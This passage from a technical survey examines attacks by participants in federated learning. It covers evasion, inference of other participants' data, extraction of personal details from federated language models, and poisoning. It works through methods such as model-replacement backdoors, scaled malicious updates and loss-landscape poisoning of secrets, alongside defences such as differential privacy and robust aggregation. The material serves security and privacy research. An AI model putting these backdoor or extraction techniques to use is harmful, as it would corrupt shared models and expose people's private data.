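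An experiment tested whether an old copy still works for an attacker that read the model during training. Training stopped after about 75 epochs, or passes through the data, and attacks were prepared on copies saved after 20, 40 and 60. Their transfer rates to the finished model were 90%, 91% and 95%. A phone that received the model about a quarter of the way through training could therefore attack the finished version with a high chance of success. This is one experiment on one network, but it suggests that "stale" access offers much less protection than the name implies. For a participant with 1% of the data, an old copy is also a far better starting point than a substitute model trained on that data alone, which had a transfer rate of 2.5%.

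Someone who can query the finished model can also train a substitute on its answers. In Li and colleagues' comparison, this did slightly better than their plain attack and worse than the attack with a federated substitute. Matching one participant's data took 500 queries, which an operator might charge for or flag as suspicious.

### Training on adversarial examples

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the trainer attacks its own model and adds the resulting adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. Formally, it looks for the parameters θ that solve

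min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum gives the worst change δ within the budget S, and the outer minimum gives the parameters that do best against it. In federated adversarial training, each participant makes adversarial examples from its own data using its current model, and the server averages the updates as usual.

Kim and colleagues tested this with adversarial examples in half of each participant's data. They also tested their own method, pFedDef, which combines adversarial training with personalised models.

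| Dataset | Defence | Clean inputs | Insider attack | Outsider attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Federated adversarial training | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| | pFedDef | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Celeba | Federated adversarial training | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| | pFedDef | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Fake News | Federated adversarial training | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| | pFedDef | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

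On CIFAR-10, federated adversarial training raised accuracy under outsider attack from 0.02 to 0.77, but accuracy under insider attack reached only 0.30. The insider also receives the hardened model and uses it to calculate its changes to the inputs. On Fake News, the defence gave no protection against insiders.

The defence therefore makes participation more valuable to an attacker. On CIFAR-10, an insider did two points more damage than an outsider before the defence was added and 47 points more afterwards. Part of this increase may come from the choice of outsider, whom Kim and colleagues describe only as having a Federated Averaging model with another random seed. An outsider who hardened its own substitute model with the same defence might do more damage.

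Li and colleagues found similar results for an attacker with the hardened model's parameters. Their adversarially trained federated ResNet50 classified 81% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 39% under attack. Xiong and colleagues report much higher accuracy under attack, between 78% and 84%, for federated adversarial training on evenly divided CIFAR-10 data, but their attacker works from a local surrogate model. The centrally trained model in one of their comparisons keeps about 94% accuracy under attack, while Li and colleagues' hardened central model kept only 46% when the attacker had its parameters and the same limit on the change per pixel. Xiong and colleagues' higher figures probably reflect a weaker attack, so they are weak evidence of how well a model would resist an insider with an exact copy.

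Uneven data weakens the defence as well. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, accuracy under attack fell to 45–49% on unevenly divided CIFAR-10 and 23–33% on unevenly divided SVHN. They propose a filter at the model's input that splits each image into components and learns to turn down those that attacks exploit. It added four to ten points on uneven CIFAR-10, but only about one to three on uneven SVHN.

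*FedAPT* (2025), which adapts models that handle both images and text, identifies one reason for the weakness. A participant whose data contain only a few classes makes adversarial examples from those classes alone, while the global model has to withstand attacks involving all classes. Computation is another obstacle on small devices, since ten attack steps require ten extra gradient calculations for each adversarial example.

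### Giving each participant a different model

Personalised federated learning lets participants learn from one another without ending up with identical models. In FedEM, the method that Kim and colleagues build on, the participants jointly train several component models (three in the experiments). Each participant then combines these in its own proportions:

h_c = π_(c,1) h_1 + π_(c,2) h_2 + π_(c,3) h_3

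Here h_c is participant c's model, and the π values are the private proportions that the participant estimates from its own data. The attacker receives the three components but not the victim's proportions, so it has grey-box knowledge.

pFedDef trains these components on adversarial examples. It also lets participants with spare computing power make more of the examples on behalf of those that can't afford to, especially where their data are similar. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under insider attack rose from 0.30 with federated adversarial training to 0.48. This is the relative gain of 60% that Kim and colleagues report as their minimum, equal to 18 percentage points. On Celeba accuracy nearly doubled, from 0.18 to 0.35.

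The price on CIFAR-10 was high. The plain shared model classified 93% of clean images correctly, compared with 66% for pFedDef, so users would see almost five times as many mistakes when nobody was attacking. Suppose a share p of all inputs are insider attacks and every mistake is equally bad. The two methods are then equally accurate when

0.93(1 − p) = 0.66(1 − p) + 0.48p

which gives p = 0.36. By this measure, pFedDef is worthwhile on CIFAR-10 only if more than a third of all inputs are attacks. A misread stop sign can do far more harm than a mislabelled holiday photograph, so an operator might accept the cost at a much lower rate. On Celeba clean accuracy didn't fall, and on Fake News it rose from 0.61 to 0.79 because personal models suited those participants better.

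An attacker who doesn't know the victim's proportions can try to compensate by working with other participants. In tests by Kim and colleagues, up to three participants with different kinds of data averaged their changes to the same input. This made attacks on FedEM more successful but had little effect on attacks on pFedDef. Kim and colleagues conclude that pFedDef would also withstand attackers who try various proportions. However, averaging a few participants' changes is a weaker test than searching for a particular victim's proportions.

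pFedDef has limits against other attacks. Kim and colleagues warn that it may not work with the aggregation rules that screen out poisoned updates, because the server has to average several components at once. Without such rules, a participant that sends very large false updates could do serious damage. Their experiments also cover only untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong answer, though a few additional tests include attacks aimed at a chosen label.

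A simpler way to make the models differ is for each participant to continue training for a while on its own data after federated adversarial training. In Kim and colleagues' tests, this raised resistance to attacks by insiders to about the level of pFedDef, but too many extra rounds reduced accuracy on clean inputs because the models overfitted their small local datasets.

Andreina and colleagues go further and let each participant choose its own network structure and training method as well as its own data. They then combine the predictions of several such models. On CIFAR-10, this improved accuracy under a strong transfer attack by up to about 40% but lowered clean accuracy by between 1.1% and 13.5%. It also rules out a shared model, because models with different structures have no common set of parameters to average. Pelta keeps a shared model and uses a trusted execution environment to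 hide part of the input-gradient calculation from the device's owner.

### Malware detectors, intrusion detectors and language models

Security software is a natural target for internal evasion because attackers choose the inputs it checks. A malware writer can keep changing a program until it passes the detector on a prepared phone, and only then release it. In *A Novel Genetic Algorithm Optimized Adversarial Attack in Federated Learning*, Nawshin, Unal and colleagues attack federated Android malware detectors by combining gradient methods with a genetic algorithm, which generates many candidate changes and repeatedly recombines the best ones.

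Taking part in federated learning also saves an attacker work when the target is a network intrusion detector. *Roadmap of Adversarial Machine Learning in Internet of Things-Enabled Security Systems* describes an attack by Qiu and colleagues on such a detector for connected devices. They first had to build a replica of the model, which federated participants can skip because they already have a copy. Recent work on federated intrusion detection has nevertheless concentrated on poisoning. *BRFID* (2026), for example, looks for network nodes that send harmful updates. Its defence is on the server, where it would find nothing wrong with a participant that sends honest updates while planning an evasion attack.

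The attack is harder against language models because words can't be changed by small numerical amounts. An attacker can still compute the gradient with respect to a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers into which it converts words, and use it to choose which words to replace. *FedEAT* (2025) applies adversarial training to the embeddings of federated language models and combines participants' updates using a geometric median, which a few extreme updates can't shift far.

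*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) studies participants who attack federated language models of seven and eight billion parameters by sending harmful updates. *SafeLM* (2026) instead measures evasion, using AdvGLUE, an existing collection of altered texts for language tasks. Accuracy fell from 87.3% on clean text to 63.7% on altered text with plain Federated Averaging, and from 86.9% to 77.3% with *SafeLM*'s own adversarial training. These figures correspond to an outsider's attack, because the texts were not tailored to the model under test. An insider could keep rewording the texts that failed until its own copy of the model gave the wrong answer.

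## What the shared model reveals about other participants' data

A participant that keeps two successive global models can use the difference between them to infer the other participants' updates, and can use those updates to infer information about their data. How much it can infer depends mostly on how many others took part.

### Subtracting one's own share

If N participants carry equal weight, the change in the global model over a round is the average of their updates:

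w_(t+1) − w_t = (u_1 + u_2 + … + u_N) / N

As in the earlier example, subtracting one's own share leaves the others' combined update, which with only two participants is exactly the other one's.

Suppose A and B from the earlier worked round train without C, with equal weights, starting again from a = 1, b = 0. A's update is (0.2, 0.2) and B's is (−0.2, −0.1). The average is (0, 0.05), so the new model is (1, 0.05). A doubles the change and subtracts its own update:

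2 × (0, 0.05) − (0.2, 0.2) = (−0.2, −0.1)

This is exactly what B sent. A can repeat the calculation that earlier let the server recover A's example. Dividing by −0.1 gives the gradient (2, 1), so B's error was 1 and its x was 2. The old model predicted 2 for that x, so the true y was 1. A has recovered B's only training example without seeing any message from B.

With 100 participants, the same subtraction gives only the mean of the other 99:

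(100 × (w_(t+1) − w_t) − u_own) / 99

If one of the 99 participants had sent a value 0.5 higher for some parameter, this mean would rise by about 0.005. If the individual values have a standard deviation of 0.2, their mean varies by about 0.2/√99 ≈ 0.02 between groups of 99, four times the effect of that one participant.

Averaging hides much less when few participants change a parameter. Language models have parameters tied to single words. If only one of the 99 participants typed the name of a rare drug, the average change to that word's parameters is small but not zero, so the attacker learns that somebody typed it.

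Exact subtraction fails in three situations. First, the attacker may not know the weights, because participants report their numbers of examples only to the server. With two participants, this leaves a single unknown number, and the attacker can try plausible values. Second, the attacker may miss rounds. A phone that joins once has only one version of the model and nothing to subtract, while a phone that joins in rounds 300 and 700 has two versions that differ by the combined effect of 400 rounds. Third, the server may add random noise to the average before sending it out, so the attacker recovers the others' mean plus the noise. Exact subtraction is therefore mainly a risk among a few institutions that train together in every round.

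### What counts as a leak

Researchers use "leakage" for several quite different results:

- In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and finds out whether it was in the training data.
- In property inference, the attacker finds out something about other participants' data that the model was not meant to learn, such as whether the people in their photographs wear glasses.
- Reconstruction of typical examples produces an input that looks like the members of a class, for instance a plausible picture of the digit 3.
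- Recovery of actual examples produces content that really was in someone's data, such as a name and address.

Any useful model reveals something about the population it learned from. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) therefore counts as leakage only what an attacker can learn from this model and could not learn from a model trained on other data of the same kind. For example, a hospital model leaks nothing about any patient by showing that smoking is associated with lung cancer, but it does leak information if it shows that a particular patient's record was among those of people with lung cancer.

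### Membership of a known record

Nasr and colleagues use the model's gradients to infer whether a record was in the training data. Training pushes the gradient of the loss towards zero for each training record, but not for other records. The attacker calculates the record's gradient on several versions of the model, then passes these gradients, the loss and the model's internal values to a classifier that estimates the probability that the record was in the training data.

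The test had four participants, one of them the attacker, and used CIFAR-100 photographs, Texas hospital discharge records, and shopping records. Half of the test records were members, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Data and network | Attacker only observes | Attacker interferes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, Alexnet | 73.1% | 76.3% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 72.2% | 76.7% |
| Hospital records | 62.4% | 66.4% |
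| Shopping records | 65.8% | 69.8% |

An attacker that interferes raises the loss on the target record x on purpose, by a step along its gradient:

W ← W + γ ∂L(x)/∂W

The attacker then uploads the result. If another participant holds x, that participant's honest training sharply reduces the loss on x again. If nobody does, the loss stays high and grows over the rounds, which makes members and non-members easier to tell apart.

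Accuracy drops quickly as the federation grows. On CIFAR-100 with Alexnet, the observing attacker was right 89.0% of the time with two participants, 78.1% with three and 67.2% with five. (For four, the paper gives 76.7% in one table and 73.1% in another.)

Several features of the experiment's design favour the attacker. The attacker trained its classifier on thousands of records that it knew were in the training data, 15,000 of them in the CIFAR-100 tests. A participant knows this about its own records but may not have as many. CIFAR-100 was also too small to give each participant 30,000 separate images, so their data overlapped and a tested image may well have been on several machines. The attack did worse on the hospital and shopping records, which did not overlap.

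The even split between members and non-members matters too. Suppose only 1% of the records that an attacker wants to check were really in the training data, and the attack is right 73% of the time on members and non-members alike. Of the records it marks as members, only about 3% would be. Gomes, Mendes and Vilela, in *Active Attribute Inference Against Well-Generalized Models In Federated Learning*, accordingly argue that false alarms matter far more than missed members in judging such attacks. (Their own attack infers a missing field of a record, and it requires a hostile server that alters the model it sends out.)

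Later work has relaxed some of these requirements and tightened others. *United We Defend* (2026) treats the other participants as possible attackers who follow the protocol and exploit how the model changes over time. *Res-MIA* (2026) needs only the final global model. Some papers that name participants as attackers give them more information than participants normally get. *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (2026) assumes the attacker can access the gradients that other participants upload, and the attacker in *Who Owns This Sample* (2025) intercepts them on the way to the server. Both attacks therefore need more than the shared model, and encrypting the traffic would prevent the interception.

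### Properties the model was never meant to learn

*Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes attacks that infer properties of other participants' data from changes in the global model. To find out whether someone's photographs show people with glasses, for example, the attacker first collects its own photographs with and without glasses. It calculates the updates that each kind would produce on each version of the global model, and trains a classifier on these labelled updates. It then subtracts its own update from the actual change in the global model and classifies the remainder.

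The attack works because a network that learns one task also separates its inputs in ways the task doesn't require. Melis and colleagues found that the lower layers of a network learning to tell men from women also grouped the faces by race.

In a first set of tests, two participants sent an update after every small batch of data. The measure of the attacker's success was AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random batch with the property than to a random batch without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When the shared task was recognising gender, the attacker could detect batches of photographs of Black people, or of people in sunglasses, with an AUC of 1.0, although neither property was noticeably correlated with gender in the data. When the task was rating online reviews of doctors, the attacker could identify the doctor's specialty almost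 perfectly.

Text and location data also allowed a simple form of membership inference. The attacker notes which words' parameters changed in each batch and checks whether any batch contains all the words of a given text. On location histories, where each place counts as a word, this attack identified every history that was in the training data. Its positive answers were 99% correct with 100 histories per batch but only 62% correct with 2,000, because a large batch contains so many places that it also matches many histories that aren't in it.

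Updates sent after every batch reveal much more than those in Federated Averaging, where each participant trains on all its data before sending anything. Melis and colleagues tested Federated Averaging with three and five participants. In half of the 16 trials, 80% of one participant's photographs showed a particular person, and in the other half nobody had photographs of that person. The attacker's scores clearly separated the two cases for two of the people but not for two others. In another run, a new participant with photographs of one of those people joined after 250 rounds, and the attacker's AUC immediately rose from around 0 to almost 1.

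The last experiment also shows how an attacker might link a finding to a particular participant. Subtraction gives the attacker the other participants' updates mixed together, so it normally can't tell whose photographs show the person. If the person appears just as a new hospital or user joins, the attacker can make a good guess that the photographs are the newcomer's.

The attack weakens as the number of participants grows, but how much depends on the kind of data. With updates after every batch, the AUC for inferring properties of photographs was still about 0.8 with 12 participants and then declined. The AUC for identifying who wrote a set of reviews remained high for many authors even with 30 participants. Melis and colleagues think this is because averaging does not hide the unusual combinations of words that some people use.

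### Typical examples of a class

In *Deep Models Under the GAN*, Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017) had a participant generate images of classes that appeared only in other participants' data. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network, the generator, produces images from random numbers and adjusts them until a second network, the discriminator, accepts them. The shared model can serve as the discriminator because it already recognizes the class the attacker wants to see.

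Suppose the victim has images of 3s, and the attacker wants to know what they look like:

1. The attacker downloads the current model and uses it as the discriminator.
2. It trains a generator to produce images that the model classifies as 3s.
3. It labels these images as belonging to an invented class and trains its local model on them.
4. It uploads the resulting update.
5. The victim's training now has to separate real 3s from the imitations, which makes the shared model more precise about what a 3 looks like.
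6. The attacker downloads the improved model and repeats the process.

In the larger test, 40 honest participants each had photographs of one person's face. The attacker, a 41st participant with no data, produced a recognisable picture of a targeted face. In the tests with digits, the images became usable once the shared model was about 80% accurate, and they were much clearer when the attacker uploaded imitations than when it only observed. The results are images for readers to judge by eye, with no success rate reported. The participants took turns updating the shared parameters, so averaging did not dilute the attacker's influence or the victim's response as it would in Federated Averaging.

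Melis and colleagues dispute that this is a leak. When a class consists of one person, all its pictures resemble each other, so any accurate classifier of that person has to contain roughly what the person looks like. When they ran a GAN attack on a gender classifier, it produced a generic female face, and nobody could tell from it whether a particular woman's photograph was in the training data. They also know of no real system in which one participant holds all the data for a class.

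Hitaj and colleagues concede that their results may not count as privacy violations, but argue that a person whose phone holds pictures of Alice would hardly be comforted to hear that the attacker's picture of her isn't one of the originals. Either view can be right, depending on what the model's classes represent. A typical example of a digit or a horse reveals nothing personal, but if each class is a person, a typical example can reveal most of what matters for privacy. A centrally trained model of this kind would reveal the same thing to anyone who received it. Federated training also lets an attacker watch the model learn and influence its training.

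### Actual text from other participants

Language models can repeat parts of their training data word for word. This is a practical concern because organisations now use federated learning to fine-tune, or further train, large language models on their own documents.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Yet Effective*, consider a federation of courts in which one court follows the protocol and never sends a false update, but uses its own case files to try to extract information about the others' cases from the shared model. Court documents resemble each other, so the words that come before a defendant's address in one court's files probably also come before addresses elsewhere. The attacker takes the 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) that precede each piece of personal information in its own files and uses them as a prompt for the model. It runs each prompt 15 times and records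 up to ten tokens of output.

The experiment divided Chinese legal documents among five participants, who fine-tuned the model together over ten rounds. The measure of success was coverage:

coverage = (victim's items that the attacker extracted) / (all the victim's items)

Both counts exclude items that also occur in the attacker's own data. The best result was 56.6%, with names, addresses and birthdays the most exposed. In one version of the attack, the attacker also trains a private copy of the model, which it never uploads, on text openings paired with personal details from its own files. This makes the copy more likely to complete such openings with personal details. The attacker can do this only because it holds the model's parameters, which gives it an advantage over someone who can only query the model.

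Coverage counts an item if any output begins with it, so a figure of 56.6% does not give the attacker a reliable list of half the victim's clients. Using 10,000 beginnings would produce 150,000 outputs, and the attacker would not know which were real or which court they came from. Some common names and dates would probably also appear in the outputs of a similar model that had not been trained on the victim's files. Coverage does not subtract these, so it measures something broader than leakage in Nasr and colleagues' sense. Hu and colleagues also removed items that began the same way as another item, to be sure which one the model had produced. Even so, an address that appears next to the right name in the output is a real disclosure, and the attacker here did not have to control many participants or interfere in any way.

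Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, add interference. Their attacker knows the format of a secret, such as a form with a social security number in it, but not the number itself. It fills in the form with random numbers and trains its local model to give these a high loss, while training normally on everything else. Its objective is

(loss on ordinary data) − α × (loss on forms with random numbers)

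and α sets how hard it pushes. When the honest participant trains on the real form, its training lowers the loss for the true number only. The wrong numbers nearby have all become unlikely, so the model can't fit the form by learning roughly what such numbers look like. It has to memorise this one. The attacker then gives the global model the beginning of the form and reads off the number.

In their tests of direct interference with training, the probability the model assigned to the secret rose from 0.01–0.04 to 0.7–0.92. In federated training, one malicious participant recovered, in the best cases, 100% of the secrets from language models and 86% from models that handle images and text. Averaging across participants weakens the attack. If the attacker has a tenth of the data, its α counts for only a tenth as much in the global model. The attacker also can't decide when the honest participant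 takes part.

| Attack by a participant | Versions of the model needed | Other participants | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership of a record (Nasr and colleagues) | Several, though newer attacks can use only the last | Much weaker with five participants than with two | Optional, adds 3 to 5 points |
| Properties of data (Melis and colleagues) | Successive pairs | Weaker beyond about a dozen, except for distinctive text | Optional |
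| Typical examples (Hitaj and colleagues) | Many, while the model is still learning | Worked with 41, when each had its own class | Optional, but much sharper images |
| Personal details in text (Hu and colleagues) | The last | Tested with five | None |
| Secrets in a known format (Al Mamun and colleagues) | One, after the secret's owner has trained | Weaker as the attacker's share of the data falls | Required |

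### Why secure aggregation does not stop a peer

Secure aggregation hides individual updates only from the server. Participants still receive the global model produced from the summed updates, and every attack in the table starts from that model.

Hitaj and colleagues made this argument against Google's protocol in 2017 but did not test it. Melis and colleagues came closer to testing it in their Federated Averaging experiments, where the attacker saw only the combined updates and still detected two of the four faces. Raj and colleagues also list property inference from the global model among the attacks that work despite secure aggregation.

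Melis and colleagues also tried simpler defenses. When participants shared only 10% of each update, the AUC for guessing which region a writer came from fell from 0.93 to 0.84. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to keep it from fitting the data too closely, made the attack slightly stronger. Limiting the model to common words or places helped more but made the model perform worse. With 1,000 places instead of 30,000, the precision of membership inference fell from 0.91 to 0.52, but the gender classifier's AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

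### A limit on what any version can reveal

Differential privacy works against peers because it limits what the global models themselves contain. Take two collections of data, D and D′, that are identical except that D′ lacks everything from one participant. Let M be the whole training procedure, including its random choices, and let its output be all the versions of the model that it releases. Training has user-level (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

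P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same is true with D and D′ exchanged. A small ε means that the models look almost the same whether or not a given person took part. The δ is a small allowance for unlikely outcomes in which this limit fails, and operators set it far below one divided by the number of participants.

Training achieves this with two changes. It first clips each update u to a maximum length C:

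u ← u × min(1, C / length of u)

The server then adds random noise to the sum, with a standard deviation proportional to C, before dividing by the number of participants. For example, B's update of (−0.2, −0.1) has a length of about 0.22, so with C = 0.1 it shrinks to about (−0.09, −0.04). If the noise on each parameter's sum has a standard deviation of 0.1, dividing by two participants reduces that to 0.05. B's contribution to the average is only (−0.045, −0.022), so A's subtraction gives mostly noise.

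With 1,000 participants, the noise in the average is 0.0001. That is as large as the most that any one participant can contribute, but tiny compared with a change common to most participants' data. The model can learn what the participants have in common while the noise hides each one's contribution. The privacy loss adds up over the rounds in which a participant takes part, so the operator has to count all of those rounds.

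Suppose an attacker thinks a certain person is equally likely to have taken part or not. With an ε of 1, and ignoring δ, nothing the attacker calculates from the models can move those odds from 1:1 to more than e:1 (about 2.7:1), so the attacker can become at most 73% sure. This holds for any attack, including ones not yet invented, even if the attacker knows everyone else's data.

The deployed keyboard models have weaker guarantees. In 2023, Google researchers reported on more than twenty Gboard language models, two of which also used secure aggregation. They gave the guarantees in a related measure, zero-concentrated differential privacy, with a parameter ρ between 0.2 and 2. A standard formula converts this into the more familiar one:

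ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

With δ at one in ten billion, ε ranges from about 4.5 to 15.6. At 4.5, the attacker in the example could in principle become 99% sure. At 15.6, the odds could rise to almost six million to one, so the formal limit alone guarantees very little privacy. These are worst-case limits, however, and an actual attacker who sees an average over thousands of phones should learn far less. The clipping and noise also apply regardless of ε.

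How much accuracy a model loses to user-level differential privacy depends heavily on the number of participants. Google researchers reported in 2017 that a next-word model trained this way lost a negligible amount of accuracy, given enough users. The 2023 models also kept their quality, helped by earlier training on public text. Melis and colleagues applied the 2017 method to a gender classifier with up to 30 participants, and the model never learned the task. They conclude that the method needs thousands of participants. The strongest protection against other participants is therefore available mainly in large fleets of phones, where averaging already hides a good deal, and not in the small groups of institutions where subtraction works best.

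Small federations can instead choose record-level differential privacy, which limits the influence of each record rather than of a participant's whole dataset. This limits membership inference for a single record, but if a participant has ten photographs of the same person, the combined limit for those ten records is ten times looser. Melis and colleagues point out that record-level privacy does not prevent property inference because it only protects individual records. Hitaj and colleagues' GAN also still produced good images under record-level noise with privacy limits of 10 and 100 for each shared parameter, which are extremely loose. At a limit of 0.01, both the GAN and the shared model failed.

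Al Mamun and colleagues claim to get past differential privacy as well. Noise and clipping did stop their model from printing the secret. They then asked for the loss of each candidate number and compared it with the loss of similar numbers:

score = (average loss of its neighbours − its own loss) / its own loss

A candidate with a loss of 2 whose neighbours average 6 scores 2, whereas one whose neighbours average 2.4 scores only 0.2. The true number tends to score higher than other candidates. This score can't defeat the guarantee, because a small ε limits everything that anyone could calculate from the model. The result implies that the limits that left the model useful were too loose to protect the secret, or that they covered a smaller unit than all the records containing it. Al Mamun and colleagues report that enough noise to stop the attack seriously damaged the model, which fits the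 first explanation.

### Whether the model itself is personal data

If a model contains personal data, the server passes that data to another party each time it sends the model to a hospital or a phone, and European data protection law applies to the transfer as well as to the training. Federated learning is usually described as keeping data on the device, but some of the information in the files would then leave it, even though the files themselves would not.

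In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the national data protection authorities, concludes that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. It leaves the authorities to assess each claim of anonymity case by case. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB issues Opinion on use of personal data in AI models*, a model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could directly or indirectly identify the people whose data went into it, or extract their data from it.

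The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees the EU's own institutions, is similarly cautious about federated learning in particular. It says the method moves less personal data around and makes large breaches less harmful. But it warns against assuming that the exchanged updates or the resulting models are anonymous, and asks for a technical and legal analysis of each system.

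The experiments suggest that a language model fine-tuned by five courts without added noise would have difficulty passing the test, because one of the courts could extract names and addresses with ordinary questions. A small keyboard model with user-level differential privacy and millions of possible participants would be much more likely to pass, although a large ε would not prove that it does. Even confirming that a person's record was in the training data can cause harm, since it reveals the person's diagnosis if every record belongs to a patient with a certain disease. An operator also has to consider attacks by other participants, who can use the parameters, earlier versions of the model and their own similar records. Tests that rely on queries from the public would miss these attacks.

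## Using knowledge of the model to corrupt it

Any participant whose update enters the average can damage the shared model. Reading the model first lets an attacker work out how large its update has to be, test the result in private, and keep the update close to what honest participants send. This advantage depends on how the server combines updates. If the server uses plain averaging, an attacker can ruin the model without seeing its parameters. Rules that shrink or discard unusual updates stop most blind attacks, but they can fail against attackers who watch how the model changes.

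### Poisoned data and poisoned updates

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar et al., 2021) sorts poisoning attacks by their goal. An untargeted attack lowers accuracy on all inputs. A targeted attack makes the model misclassify particular inputs, such as ten chosen photographs. A backdoor attack makes it misclassify any input with a certain property. That property may occur naturally, like racing stripes on a car, or the attacker may add it, like a small shape in the corner of a picture.

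Untargeted poisoning lowers a model's accuracy, though an operator may not notice a small loss. If an attack holds accuracy at 80% when the model could have reached 85%, the operator may believe 80% is the best it can do. A backdoor leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs almost unchanged, so tests on ordinary data miss it.

A backdoor also saves the attacker work later. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, give the example of an attacker who wants cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. An evasion attack would require altering hundreds of billboards, whereas a backdoor makes every car that runs the model misread the unaltered advertisement.

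In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training examples, for instance by mislabeling them, while in model poisoning the attacker writes the update directly. Data poisoning is less powerful because the resulting update must be one that training on some dataset could produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to either number is always 0 or 1, whatever the data, but an attacker who writes the update can set the gradient to any value.

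### Replacing the model in one round

The averaging formula for N participants of equal weight, used earlier to infer other people's updates, also tells an attacker what to send:

w_(t+1) = w_t + (u_1 + u_2 + … + u_N) / N

Suppose participant N is the attacker and wants the next global model to be X, a model that does the ordinary task well but contains a backdoor. Setting w_(t+1) equal to X and solving for the attacker's update gives

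u_N = N(X − w_t) − (u_1 + … + u_(N−1))

The attacker doesn't know the other updates. Late in training, however, honest updates mostly reflect the peculiarities of each participant's data and nearly cancel out, so the attacker can ignore them:

u_N ≈ N(X − w_t)

The server's division by N then cancels the attacker's multiplication. The attacker has w_t because the server sent it, and gets X by training w_t further on a mixture of ordinary and backdoored examples. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement.

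With 100 participants, an attacker who wants to change a parameter from 1.25 to 1.35, a difference of 0.10, sends an update of 100 × 0.10 = 10.

| Situation | Attacker sends | Sum of the 99 honest updates | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late in training, no scaling | 0.10 | 0.5 | 1.256 |
| Late in training, scaled by 100 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.355 |
| Early in training, scaled by 100 | 10 | 19.8 | 1.548 |

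The attacker's change almost disappears unless the attacker scales it. Scaling brings the result within 0.005 of the target, but early in training the attacker misses by nearly 0.2 because the honest participants still agree on large changes.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In the first, 100 participants trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, with ten selected per round, and the attacker wanted the model to classify cars with certain features as birds. In the second, 83,293 Reddit users trained a next-word model, with 100 selected per round, and the attacker wanted the model to finish certain sentences with a chosen word. A single attacker, selected in a single round, raised accuracy on the backdoor task to almost 100% without affecting the main task. Poisoned data alone did not achieve this in one round.

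With repeated attempts, an attacker who controlled 1% of the participants did as well on the image task as a data-poisoning attacker who controlled 20%. On the word task, controlling eight users was enough to reach 50% backdoor accuracy on average. The paper is inconsistent about how many users a data-poisoning attacker would need. Its introduction gives 400, but its results give 2.5% of participants, which would be about 2,000.

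After the attack, honest training gradually overwrites the backdoor. Backdoors planted very early disappeared quickly, while those planted near convergence tended to last. A trigger that resembles other participants' data also fades sooner than an unusual sentence, because few other participants update the parameters for the unusual sentence's words. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) says model replacement can be highly effective but is less realistic than submitting backdoored updates over many rounds, because model replacement requires more control over training.

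Model replacement can also undo the adversarial training described earlier. *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) studies participants who replace a hardened global model with one that is easy to fool, so that evasion attacks work again. Because the server sends out only hardened models, a few cooperating participants first extract an unhardened model from the hardened one during training, which requires them to read the hardened model.

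### A cap on the size of updates

The scaled update in the example is 100 times as large as the change the attacker wants. A server can limit it by norm-bounding, which is the clipping step of differential privacy without the noise. With a limit of 0.5, the attacker's update of 10 becomes 0.5 and moves the average by 0.005 instead of 0.10. To get the full change in one round, the attacker would need 20 participants sending updates at the limit. The attacker could also spread the attack over 20 rounds, but honest participants' training in the meantime might undo the change.

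Clipping updates does not remove backdoors that need only small changes. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested clipping together with noise in rounds of 1,000 participants, and the backdoor still worked if the attacker controlled at least 5% of them. Of ten trigger sentences, five needed updates above the clipping limit used in one set of tests. Tighter limits and more noise stopped the attack but also made the model much worse at its main task. Still, 5% of a round is 50 devices, and if 0.1% of a large fleet is hostile, random selection will practically never pick 50 hostile devices for the same round.

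The server must also be able to enforce the limit on update size. Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, so an attacker can ignore an instruction to shrink its own update. In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues described building a size check into the protocol as a difficult open problem.

### Rules that discount outliers

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule, such as the median, that a few extreme updates can't move far. If four honest participants send 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 for some parameter and an attacker sends 10, the average is 2.16 but the median is 0.2.

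| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Adds all values and divides by five | 2.16 |
| Norm-bounding at 0.5 | Shrinks the 10 to 0.5, then averages | 0.26 |
| Median | Takes the middle value | 0.20 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest value, then averages | 0.23 |
| Krum | Keeps the one update closest to its nearest neighbours | 0.20 |
| Multi-Krum, keeping four | Repeats Krum's choice four times, then averages | 0.20 |

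The median and trimmed mean treat each parameter separately, while Krum and Multi-Krum compare whole updates. The trimmed mean and the Krum rules need an estimate of the number of attackers. If the server drops one value at each end and two attackers are present, one attacker's value may remain.

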